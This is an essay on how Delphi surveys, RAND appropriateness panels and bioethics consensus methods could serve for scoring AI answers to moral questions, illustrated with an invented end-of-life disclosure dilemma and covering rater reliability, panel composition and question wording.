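# Delphi Methods and Bioethics Consensus Panels as Models for Judging AI Moral Answers

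## Why AI moral answers are judged by panels, and what a panel can measure

People ask AI systems moral questions, and researchers who evaluate those systems need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Usually, a panel of lay or expert raters reads the answers and scores them. Medicine and bioethics have used similar panels for decades to decide which treatments are appropriate or what a hospital should do in a disputed case. How well their procedures suit AI answers depends on what evaluators want the score to measure.

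In an invented case, a woman tells an AI system that her father is dying of a cancer that has spread. The doctors have told her the diagnosis, but he has said he does not want to hear it. She asks whether she should tell him anyway. The system answers that she should not for now, because the wish concerns his own life and the news would not change his treatment. It adds that she should check that he still means it, ask whether there is anything he would want to settle if time were short, and reply truthfully if he asks her outright.

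An evaluator can check a sum by doing the arithmetic, or a weather forecast by waiting a day, but no later event will settle whether this answer is good. Even if the father dies calmly without knowing, he might have used the time differently had he known. Silence might also have been the right choice given what she knew, even if he finds out and is furious.

Written rules answer part of the question. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, physicians should honor a patient's request not to receive certain information if it seems to reflect the patient's genuine wishes. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) entitles people to know the information collected about their health and protects a wish not to know. But these rules cover medicine, not a daughter's conduct, and they don't settle whether a frightened man's refusal is his genuine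 wish.

Most evaluators have nonetheless worked as if moral questions had an answer key. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, which ranged from crowd-workers' labels to expert opinion. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds whether or not it matched a particular reference. The paper argues that moral ground truth is unattainable outside extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree on most problems of any complexity, and turning their disagreement into one correct label requires an aggregation rule. Different rules give different labels, and there is no agreed way to choose among them.

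They also warn that aggregated judgments can be inconsistent even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose three raters agree that the daughter should stay silent if and only if her father's refusal is genuine and a genuine refusal binds his family. Ann accepts both premises and favors silence. Ben thinks the refusal is genuine but not binding, and Carla thinks a genuine refusal would be binding but doubts that this one is genuine, so both favor telling the father. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion. Counting votes on the premises therefore produces an answer key that favors silence, while counting votes on the conclusion produces one that favors telling him.

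Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to judge the scoring rubrics. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote detailed rubrics for what a good analysis of each case should do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44 percent of these rubrics failed the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting them to meet that requirement raised the models' scores on the same responses by an average of 18.4 points.

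### What a score might stand for

If a panel rates the AI's answer to the daughter 7 out of 9, that rating could represent what people think now, what experts agree on, or what people would endorse after reflection. In practice, these have differed on whether to tell patients they are dying.

What people currently think depends heavily on which people are asked. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether a doctor should tell a patient about a cancer that has spread. Forty-seven percent of Korean Americans said yes, compared with 65 percent of Mexican Americans, 87 percent of European Americans and 88 percent of African Americans. In every group, at least 90 percent thought the family should be told. At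 those rates, a sample made up of four European Americans for every Korean American would be 79 percent in favor of telling the patient, while a sample with the reverse proportions would be 55 percent in favor.

Expert agreement can differ from lay opinion by at least as much. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, a paper about Saudi Arabia that also reviews older Western surveys, reports that 63 percent of American adults in 1948 clearly said yes when asked whether a person with cancer should be told, as did 64 percent in 1955 and 60 percent in 1962. Of 219 Chicago physicians surveyed in 1961, 90 percent said they generally did not tell patients they had cancer. An AI answer recommending disclosure would have done well with a public panel that year and very badly with a medical one.

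An *endorsable answer* is one that people would still accept after informed and careful reflection. This is presumably what matters for a daughter making a choice she cannot take back, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure, since most people never do the reflecting. First impressions are unreliable evidence of it because irrelevant features such as length and style often sway human raters, as Lazar notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). A long, warm reply might please someone who would think less of it after talking with a hospice nurse. The panel therefore serves as a *proxy judge*, a person or group whose verdict counts as evidence of what others would endorse on reflection.

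People can reflect carefully and still reach different moral conclusions. Because Lazar assumes that liberal democracies contain deep moral disagreement, he evaluates whether an AI response is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. On that approach, a panel might be able to endorse both "respect his silence" and "tell him gently", and its job would be to rule out the answers it could not endorse.

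### Rawls on whose judgments count

A panel can stand in for reflection only if its members and their working conditions are suitable. The philosopher John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) describes what might make them so. His competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the particular facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which for Rawls meant following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for one's own biases. The judge must understand the conflicting interests sympathetically, through experience or imagination, and weigh each as carefully as if it were the judge's own.

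Rawls deliberately left a judge's conclusions out of his criteria for competence. He wanted the agreement of competent judges to count as evidence for moral principles, so defining competence as accepting those principles would have been circular. An evaluator who recruits panelists for their sound views on disclosure, and then cites their agreement about disclosure as evidence, is making the same kind of circular argument.

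Competent people can still judge badly in bad conditions, so Rawls put seven conditions on the judgment itself:

- The judge is safe from the consequences of the decision.
- The judge stands to gain nothing personally by it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not especially difficult one. Hypothetical cases do not count.
- A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
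- The judge feels certain.
- The judgment is stable: competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
- The judgment is intuitive, in the sense that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles.

Few panels that grade AI answers could meet all of these conditions. The daughter's dilemma is hypothetical to anyone rating it, and nobody has heard from the father. The daughter knows more than any rater could, but she has a great deal at stake. Some of the conditions matter less for grading than they did for Rawls, though. He excluded judgments made by consciously applying principles because he wanted to test principles against the judgments, which would have been circular. An evaluator who only wants to grade an answer doesn't have that problem. The conditions that still matter are relevant knowledge, time and calm, and the absence of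 a personal stake, and a moral judgment that meets them is a *considered judgment* in the sense that panels need.

Rawls looked for agreement because he thought individual predilections tend to cancel out across many judges and many cases. Whatever stays constant is then more likely to reflect moral insight, if there is such a thing, than principles one person makes up alone. But he did not treat agreement as proof. Sometimes a principle that has passed other tests conflicts with a whole group of considered judgments, and people who think it over give up the judgments. His example was judgments that blame people for traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to.

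R. M. Hare and Peter Singer objected that Rawls's method was subjectivist, and Singer also called it relativist. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), O'Neil replied that the method relies on judgments that competent judges share, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. O'Neil allowed that different societies might hold conflicting but equally valid sets of judgments. The Los Angeles figures make that possibility hard to dismiss, although they come from a survey, and the respondents might have disagreed less after reflection.

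The stability condition is the one that causes problems for AI evaluation. Rawls gave the example of a group of competent judges in which a third decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third cannot say, and he held that none of them has made a considered judgment. Applied strictly, the condition excludes every question on which a good panel splits, and the daughter's question may be one of them. Evaluators cannot simply drop such questions, because users will keep asking them. Some researchers now treat raters' disagreement as information about the item, and *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) traces this shift in work on AI annotation.

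### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or parallel judgments agree. *Validity* is whether a judgment measures what people use it to measure, which here is endorsement on reflection. Reliability is much easier to quantify than validity.

Raw percentage agreement is a poor number to use, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how researchers check measurements made with language models, warns that uncorrected figures can inflate apparent reliability. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Suppose two raters each mark 100 AI answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

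| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: unacceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater accepts 80 percent of the answers. If they handed out marks at random at those rates, both would accept 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the answers and both would reject 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

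kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had accepted only half the answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Two experts who graded AI responses against the criteria in *MoReBench* reached a kappa of 0.75. They judged only whether a response met a written criterion, a narrower task than judging whether it was good moral advice.

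For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 9, evaluators often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences in quality between the answers. The rest arises because raters differ in severity, disagree about particular answers or make mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.269 for clinical experts' ratings of AI responses on mental health, so about 27 percent of the variance came from differences between the responses. The correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If they are all about equally good, it will be low even when the raters never differ by more than a point.

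A score that depends mostly on who gave it carries little information about the answer, so low reliability weakens validity. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) caution that close agreement may reflect shared biases. A judge who gives every answer the same mark is also perfectly consistent, but those marks cannot distinguish better answers from worse ones.

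*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns this into a test for AI judges. A verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality of a text alone, and should change when a small edit alters that quality. Seven judges, tested across four domains, scored 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second. The same test would work on a human panel. The panel's score for the AI's advice should stay the same if the father lives in a different town, but the score for the same advice should fall sharply if his words are changed to "I want to know everything". If it stays at 7 after that second edit, the panel is probably rating the tone.

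Doctors are an example of raters who agreed closely and then, as a profession, reversed their view. In a 1961 questionnaire, 90 percent of physicians preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) reports the results of sending the same questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell. Two doctors picked at random from the 1961 respondents would have agreed about 82 percent of the time (0.90² + 0.10²), and two from the later group about 94 percent. A doctor from the 1961 group and a doctor from the later group would have agreed about 12 percent of the time.

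The samples differed, and most of the later group never replied. Some of the reversal may also have been a sensible response to better treatment. Still, physicians in both surveys said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience, yet they reached opposite policies. If the 1961 consensus was a mistake, no reliability statistic calculated that year could have revealed it. The later consensus is not a safe guide to the daughter's case either, because the question was about cancer patients in general and her father has asked not to know.

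The procedures used in medicine and bioethics differ mainly in when panel members learn what the others think. With independent ratings, they never do, because each person scores privately and the evaluator combines the scores. In a Delphi survey, members answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. (The AI model named Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021 to make moral judgments, is a different thing.) Members of a rate-discuss-rerate panel score privately, meet to discuss the scores and then score privately again, as in the RAND/UCLA method for classifying medical treatments as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. Ethics committees and national commissions talk from the start and try to produce a *consensus verdict*, a single answer that the members agree to give jointly, even if some of them privately disagree.

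## Who sits on the panel and how the question is put

Before a panel can score the AI's answer to the daughter, somebody has to choose the panelists and write the question. People who write medical guidelines make the same two choices, and they have no answer key either. Raine, Sanderson and Black observe in *Developing clinical guidelines* that no standard can exist for checking whether a consensus guideline is valid, and conclude that its makers must be rigorous about whom they involve and how they structure the process.

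### Practitioners favor what they practice

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared the results of different panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than did those who don't. People who had to meet a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Differences between countries followed no clear pattern, and apart from specialty there was little general evidence on how members' characteristics affect the result.

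For example, RAND, an American non-profit research organization, convened two panels in 1990 and 1991 to rate when spinal manipulation is appropriate for back pain. The project's leader, Paul Shekelle, described the panel that mixed professions in a talk printed in Dynamic Chiropractic as *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*. Its members were three chiropractors, two orthopedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family practitioner with training in manipulation. They rated 1,550 "indications", each a description of a type of patient, and found manipulation appropriate for 7 percent, inappropriate for 60 percent and equivocal for the rest.

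*The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) reports on a panel made up entirely of chiropractors, who rated 1,570 indications. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compares this panel with a mixed one. The chiropractors were more likely to call an indication appropriate, but both panels rejected more indications than they approved. The comparison probably understates the gap between chiropractors and non-chiropractors, since a third of the mixed panel were chiropractors.

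The same kind of gap can exist inside a single panel. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared the ratings of the three vascular surgeons and the six other physicians on a RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Across 782 indications, the surgeons' ratings for appropriateness averaged 5.1 on the nine-point scale and the others' averaged 4.5. On the 221 indications that the panel considered for necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

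Even a half-point difference can matter because RAND panels classify treatments by the median rating, which can change sharply with the panel's makeup. Suppose three surgeons rate an indication 7 and the six other panelists rate it 5. The median is 5, which counts as uncertain. With six surgeons and three others giving the same ratings, the median would be 7, which counts as appropriate.

None of these studies can show which group was right. A surgeon earns a living from the operation but also knows it better than the other panelists do. Shekelle added that no specialty sees all the patients with a given problem, so a heart surgeon and a family doctor form their views on different people. A palliative care doctor who tells patients hard news every week might rate disclosure to the father highly because it is their usual practice or because they know more about it. I also expect the finding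 about performance criteria to apply to AI panels, where a developer's own staff may be poor judges of the criteria their model has to meet.

Murphy, Black and colleagues recommend a panel of similar members for finding common ground and a mixed panel for exploring uncertainty in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*. An evaluator who wants high agreement can therefore make it more likely by recruiting similar people. The researchers also conclude that, within a profession, it matters little which individuals sit on the panel if it is large enough. I am less sure that this holds for AI advice, since psychiatrists have given conflicting ratings to the same AI replies.

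### Are ethicists better judges?

In the mid-twentieth century, leading moral philosophers denied having the expertise that seems to make ethicists the obvious choice for a panel on moral answers. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong, and A. J. Ayer thought it was a mistake to look to them for guidance. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so being honest does not make someone an expert in anything.

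Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that caring is enough only when the case is simple. If a wealthy man overpays you, it would be honest to say so, but it might be charitable to give the money to famine relief. To decide what to do, you have to gather facts, work out which are relevant, combine them with your basic moral position and watch for bias. Someone wondering whether to eat meat, for example, needs to know how farms treat animals and how a vegetarian diet affects health, and must allow for any bias towards meat that comes from liking the taste. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge or time.

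That argument supports ethicists less than it first appears to, because an evaluator can also give time and information to a nurse or a retired bus driver. The philosopher's remaining advantage is familiarity with moral argument.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether that familiarity makes moral judgments more stable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem. In the "switch" case, someone diverts a runaway vehicle from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the "push" case, someone shoves a person into its path to save the five. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'.

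Order also changed which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Sixty-two percent endorsed it in one order and 46 percent in the other.

The follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), used cases that most philosophers would recognize, so any benefit of expertise was more likely to appear. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Across all respondents, 24 percent gave "push" and "switch" the same rating when they saw "switch" first, and 45 percent did when they saw it second. Professors who specialized in ethics were no less affected by the order. The share of them who rated a pair of trolley cases alike was 26 percent in one order and 56 percent in the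 other, compared with 42 and 52 percent for the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups' shifts could be due to chance.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Another version describes the same programs by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79 percent when they were described as deaths. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

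Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants. The effects of order and wording were no smaller among participants asked to reflect, or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion.

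These shifts might be rational. A reader could take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than the stated numbers suggest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the pattern should then have stayed the same when the scenario came second, but it weakened. They would also have expected it to be smaller among experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact. I find that fairly convincing. A larger limitation is that participants spent only a minute and a half alone with a trolley problem, without arguing with a colleague or coming back to the case the next day. The experiment still undermines the idea that an ethicist's quick score out of 9 deserves more trust than anyone else's.

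### Seeing what matters in a case

Ethicists may still be useful for something other than their verdicts. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a lecture looking back on his earlier paper, Singer (2015) noted that Broad had still given philosophers a real job, which was to analyze moral concepts, draw distinctions, clear up confusions and see whether beliefs fit together. Singer also remarked that philosophers do not grade student essays by whether they agree with them. On this view, an ethicist might be good at noticing that the AI's answer relies on a refusal the father made while frightened, but no better than the nurse at deciding whether to tell him.

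Some evidence supports this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on simple math problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Neither result tests whether philosophers notice the considerations in a hard moral case, so the claim is plausible but mostly untested.

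Philosophers also disagree about whether they should accept the title of moral expert. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common reasons for doubting their expertise, including the extreme disagreement among philosophers and the lack of a clear way to identify experts, but still argues against the title. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, approach the question through tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. If some moral expertise is tacit, a hospice nurse may have expertise that a philosophy degree does not provide.

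### Patients and other lay members

Patients and doctors can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently. Patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can lead to strokes, care more about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding bleeding than the physicians who treat it. The daughter's question involves a similar choice, between a few calm months and a chance to settle one's affairs. People who have been seriously ill may know things about that choice that their doctors don't. They also help balance the professional preferences seen in the RAND panels.

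I would not count on briefing professionals about patients' preferences as a substitute for including patients on the panel. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes two RAND panels that rated spinal manipulation and mobilization for chronic pain a second time, with presentations on patients' preferences and on costs. Panelists attributed changes in only 8 of 8,100 ratings for back pain and 162 of 8,184 for neck pain to patients' preferences, though they may have already taken those preferences into account.

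Some panels on ethical matters give patients a large share of the seats. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* used a 14-member panel to rate recommendations on informed consent in clinical studies. The panel had five patient representatives, three ethics experts, three investigators, two representatives of the drug industry and a regulator.

People who sit on a panel may still have little influence on it. In one guideline program in the north of England, individual patients spoke infrequently and had trouble with the technical language. These problems should be smaller when the question is about a father and a daughter. Personal history is harder to deal with. A widow who kept a diagnosis from her husband knows what it was like, but she also has a reason to want that choice to have been right, and Rawls's conditions would exclude a judge with such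 a stake. A panel could handle this by recruiting several people whose experiences incline them toward different answers.

Even then, a few lay members cannot represent a public as divided as the older people of Los Angeles County were about telling patients. Raine and colleagues suggest sending a random sample of a panel's results to a larger group with a similar makeup to see whether it agrees.

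### What the panel has to go on

An English research program tested the effects of membership and briefing together. Sixteen groups, with 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals between them, rated four treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. The treatments were antidepressants and three kinds of psychological therapy. As Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, explain, the organizers varied three things:

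- The group contained only general practitioners, or a mix of both professions.
- Its members received a review of the research literature, or did not.
- They assumed the resources that the National Health Service really had, or ideal ones.

Each of the eight combinations had two groups, and all sixteen worked as rate-discuss-rerate panels.

The groups' judgments agreed with the research evidence in 51 percent of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when a group had the literature review, when it contained only general practitioners, and when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. The assumption about resources made no difference. A similar briefing for the daughter's case might cover how often patients who refuse information later ask for it. I expect panelists with firm views on honesty would resist some of it.

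*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) examined how much members of the same group differed from one another. None of the three design choices had a significant effect. Members of groups without the literature review agreed with one another about as much as members of groups with it, but their verdicts matched the evidence less often. An evaluator could not have identified the informed groups from the spread of scores alone.

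Hutchings and Raine prefer mixed groups because they can take account of a wider range of opinions, but in this experiment the groups made up only of general practitioners were closer to the evidence. In a larger analysis that included four groups who never met, Carpenter and colleagues found that mental health professionals initially rated cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points higher than general practitioners did. Age and sex made much less difference. Willingness to take part may also matter, since only 5.8 percent of the general practitioners and 15.5 percent of the mental health professionals invited to the meetings completed the first round.

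The details of a case affect agreement too. Hutchings and colleagues found closer consensus when the patient was depressed or willing to try any treatment. Murphy and colleagues advise stating such context explicitly, because it matters as much as the medical facts. If the description of the father doesn't mention whether he has made a will, panelists will make different assumptions about it.

An evaluator also has to decide which cases to include. Shekelle warned that the 7 percent of indications rated appropriate was not the percentage of patients who should have manipulation, because the list contained many rare conditions and a chiropractor's patients mostly have common ones. Likewise, an AI system that fails on 60 percent of a set of unusual dilemmas might still answer most users well.

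### Three questions about one answer

Another problem, which Shekelle acknowledged, was that nobody had told the back pain panelists what to compare manipulation with. For the same patient, one panelist might have compared it with bed rest and painkillers, and another with surgery. Their scores would then differ partly because they were answering different questions.

The same thing can easily happen with "How good is this answer?" A panelist might take it as a question about the verdict, the reasoning, or whether an AI system should be giving such an answer at all. Here are some invented ratings from 1 to 9 for the AI's advice to the daughter:

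| | Is silence right for now? | Is the reasoning good? | Is it acceptable for an AI system to give this answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice nurse | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Ethicist | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Former patient | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The nurse has watched families run out of time and would tell the father, but thinks the answer considers the right things and a daughter could reasonably follow it. The former patient once refused a prognosis and agrees with the advice, but thinks a system that has never met the father should first send the daughter to the hospice team. If the evaluator asks only how good the answer is, the nurse might score the verdict (3), the ethicist the reasoning (8) and the former patient the acceptability (5). These scores would look like deep disagreement, even though all three panelists are within a point of each other on the reasoning.

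Asking the questions separately also makes it easier to choose the panel. Ethicists' expertise applies most to the question about reasoning. Nurses and former patients have more to offer on whether silence is right. The question of whether an AI system may give the answer needs a broader group because it concerns everyone who might receive that answer, including families who would never tell a parent that they are dying and those who would never hide it.

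Each question still needs careful wording. "Should she respect his wish not to know?" and "Should she keep his diagnosis from him?" both ask whether she should stay silent, but given the experiments on philosophers, I expect any panel to score them differently. The acceptability question also needs to state the alternative to the system's advice. A panelist who imagines the system refusing to help will probably rate its advice higher than one who imagines the daughter talking to a hospice social worker.

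## How a Delphi survey works, and how it has been used on ethical questions

The Delphi survey was the first formal method for collecting and combining experts' answers. It began when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, two researchers at RAND, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After more rounds of questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360.

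*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states that the method's purpose is to obtain the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. The experts' estimates at first differed by a factor of 100 and ended between 167 and 360, a factor of about two, but nobody could check whether the right number was in that range. Likewise, when a panel converges on a moral question, nobody can check whether its answer is right.

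### From the first questionnaire to the final score

*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) lists four parts of a Delphi survey: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers.

Only the organizers know who the panelists are. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) wanted anonymity to keep dominant people from swaying the group. Whoever talks most has a lot of influence, but how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. On a panel about the daughter's dilemma, anonymity would let a hospice nurse contradict a professor of ethics, and let either of them change their mind without losing face.

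In the classic version, the first questionnaire contains open questions, and the organizers turn the replies into statements for the panel to rate. Many organizers now write the statements themselves, and some send a review of the research with them. Each panelist rates the statements alone and explains the ratings.

Between rounds, the organizers send everyone a summary. Suppose eleven panelists rate the statement that silence is right for now on a scale from 1 to 9, and their scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The nurse, who gave the 3, learns that the median is 6 and that the middle half of the scores runs from 4 to 7. She may also see comments, such as a former patient's remark that being told would have ruined his last good summer. Then she rates the statement again.

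*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires in which people outside that middle range, here the nurse and the two people who gave an 8, must defend their answers or reconsider them. The rule brings out arguments that the others may not have thought of, but only the people who disagree have to justify their answers. The ethicist who gave a 6 can leave the box blank, and so can the nurse if she moves up to 4.

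The rounds end when the answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a set number of rounds, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. The choice matters for moral questions because organizers who stop only at consensus will keep questioning a divided panel, and each round gives the holdouts another reason to give in or quit. If organizers stop when answers are stable, they can report a lasting split as the result.

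The final result is usually a median with some measure of spread. Nobody has to sign a joint statement, and the nurse's rating of 3 still counts if she keeps it. But the process is slow. Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, estimates that a two-round survey takes two to six months. By then, a company may have replaced the AI system that gave the answer.

### What counts as consensus

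To identify which statements the panel agreed on, most organizers also set a *consensus threshold*, a share of agreement fixed in advance. There is no standard figure. MacFarlane and Zierhut list 11 consensus studies in genetic counseling. Five used thresholds of 70 to 80 percent, and one stopped because few answers were still changing. The other five did not report a rule, although two of them still announced "consensus" or "strong agreement".

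Consensus percentages also differ in what they measure. One of the studies required more than 75 percent of panelists to choose the same point on the scale, while another required more than 70 percent to call an item essential. If every panelist gave the AI's answer a 5 out of 9, the panel would meet the first kind of rule without endorsing the answer.

The options on the form also affect whether a panel reaches consensus. If the rule is 75 percent agreement, a panelist who ticks "undecided" counts against consensus. Without that option, the same person has to agree or disagree, which may bring a statement up to the threshold. Many careful people might want to tick "undecided" on a question as hard as the daughter's.

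### Versions for value questions

Dalkey recognized that value judgments were a problem for his method, since the prevailing opinion was that they could not be accurate or inaccurate. He suggested assuming that a correct judgment existed and testing what would follow. If it did exist, answers should cluster instead of spreading evenly or splitting into two camps, they should converge after feedback, and similar groups should reach similar results.

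Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, tested Delphi on value questions with two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students listed and rated the values they thought important to higher education and to quality of life. Their ratings mostly clustered around a single peak, the two groups' results correlated highly, and opinions converged about as much as they do on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value questions as well as factual ones.

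These tests are too easy to pass. The Chicago physicians of 1961 mostly agreed on not telling patients they had cancer, and a second group of Chicago physicians would very likely have agreed with them. A failure is also hard to interpret, because people might split into two camps by answering carelessly or by disagreeing after careful thought. The students also had an easier task than the daughter, because they could call both honesty and kindness important without choosing between them.

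Other researchers kept the rounds but changed the goal. In Murray Turoff's policy Delphi, the goal is to find the strongest opposing views on an issue. In Shang's description, the organizers promote disagreement, explore the reasons for it and then have the panelists evaluate the options again. MacFarlane and Zierhut instead describe a policy Delphi as a way to draw up a broad list of options and then seek consensus among the people a policy affects, so readers can learn little from the name alone about what a panel did. For the daughter's case, Turoff's approach would produce the best arguments for telling the father and for silence. An evaluator could then check whether the AI's answer deals with both.

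The "ethical Delphi", which European researchers developed to assess new biotechnologies, has a similar purpose. It maps the ethical issues that experts see in a technology and where they disagree, without requiring them to reach a shared verdict.

Hiriscau, Stingelin-Giles and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*, also used a Delphi survey to list issues. Their 34 experts included researchers from a European project on preventing suicide among adolescents. The first round produced 40 items, and the second cut them to 25 on which researchers wanted guidance, including the confidentiality of sensitive data and whether a minor can consent alone. Agreeing on a list of issues does not settle how to resolve them, which is the hardest part. Even if every panelist has confirmed that confidentiality is an issue, a researcher who learns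 that a 15-year-old is taking drugs still has to decide whether to tell the parents.

### Thirteen bioethicists and six failed questions

Some panels do try to agree on substance. For *Ethics of overtreatment and undertreatment in older adults with cancer* (2025), DuMontier, Dale and colleagues surveyed 13 American and Canadian biomedical ethics experts about two definitions the team had published earlier. Overtreatment included giving a frail patient intensive treatment when something gentler would do more good, and undertreatment included giving a fit older patient gentler treatment when something more intensive would.

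The first questionnaire had 16 questions. Eight were about whether the two definitions reflected each of four principles: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The rest were mostly about how overtreatment and undertreatment arise when principles conflict. The threshold was 75 percent, or ten of the 13 people.

Ten questions passed. All 13 panelists agreed that the definition of overtreatment reflected beneficence and nonmaleficence. Twelve agreed that overtreatment can happen when oncologists put too much weight on a treatment's benefits and too little on its harms. Six questions failed. Five of these were about whether a definition reflected a principle, and the other was about oncologists' professional ethics.

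The panelists' written comments suggested that some were confused. Several objected that overtreatment violates ethical principles instead of reflecting them. Others could not tell whether the questions were about individual patients or the whole health system.

Nine of the 13 then joined a one-hour video discussion. The researchers explained that they were asking about individual patients, and that a definition could relate to a principle through either adherence or violation. Afterwards, they changed "reflects" to "related to" and "autonomy" to "respect for autonomy", split the question about professional ethics in two, and added two questions about what makes a treatment recommendation unethical. All 13 panelists filled in the second questionnaire. The panel reached consensus on every question except the two about justice.

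### A change of mind or a change of question

The survey can't show that an hour's discussion changed any of the bioethicists' minds, because none of the six failed questions was repeated in its original form.

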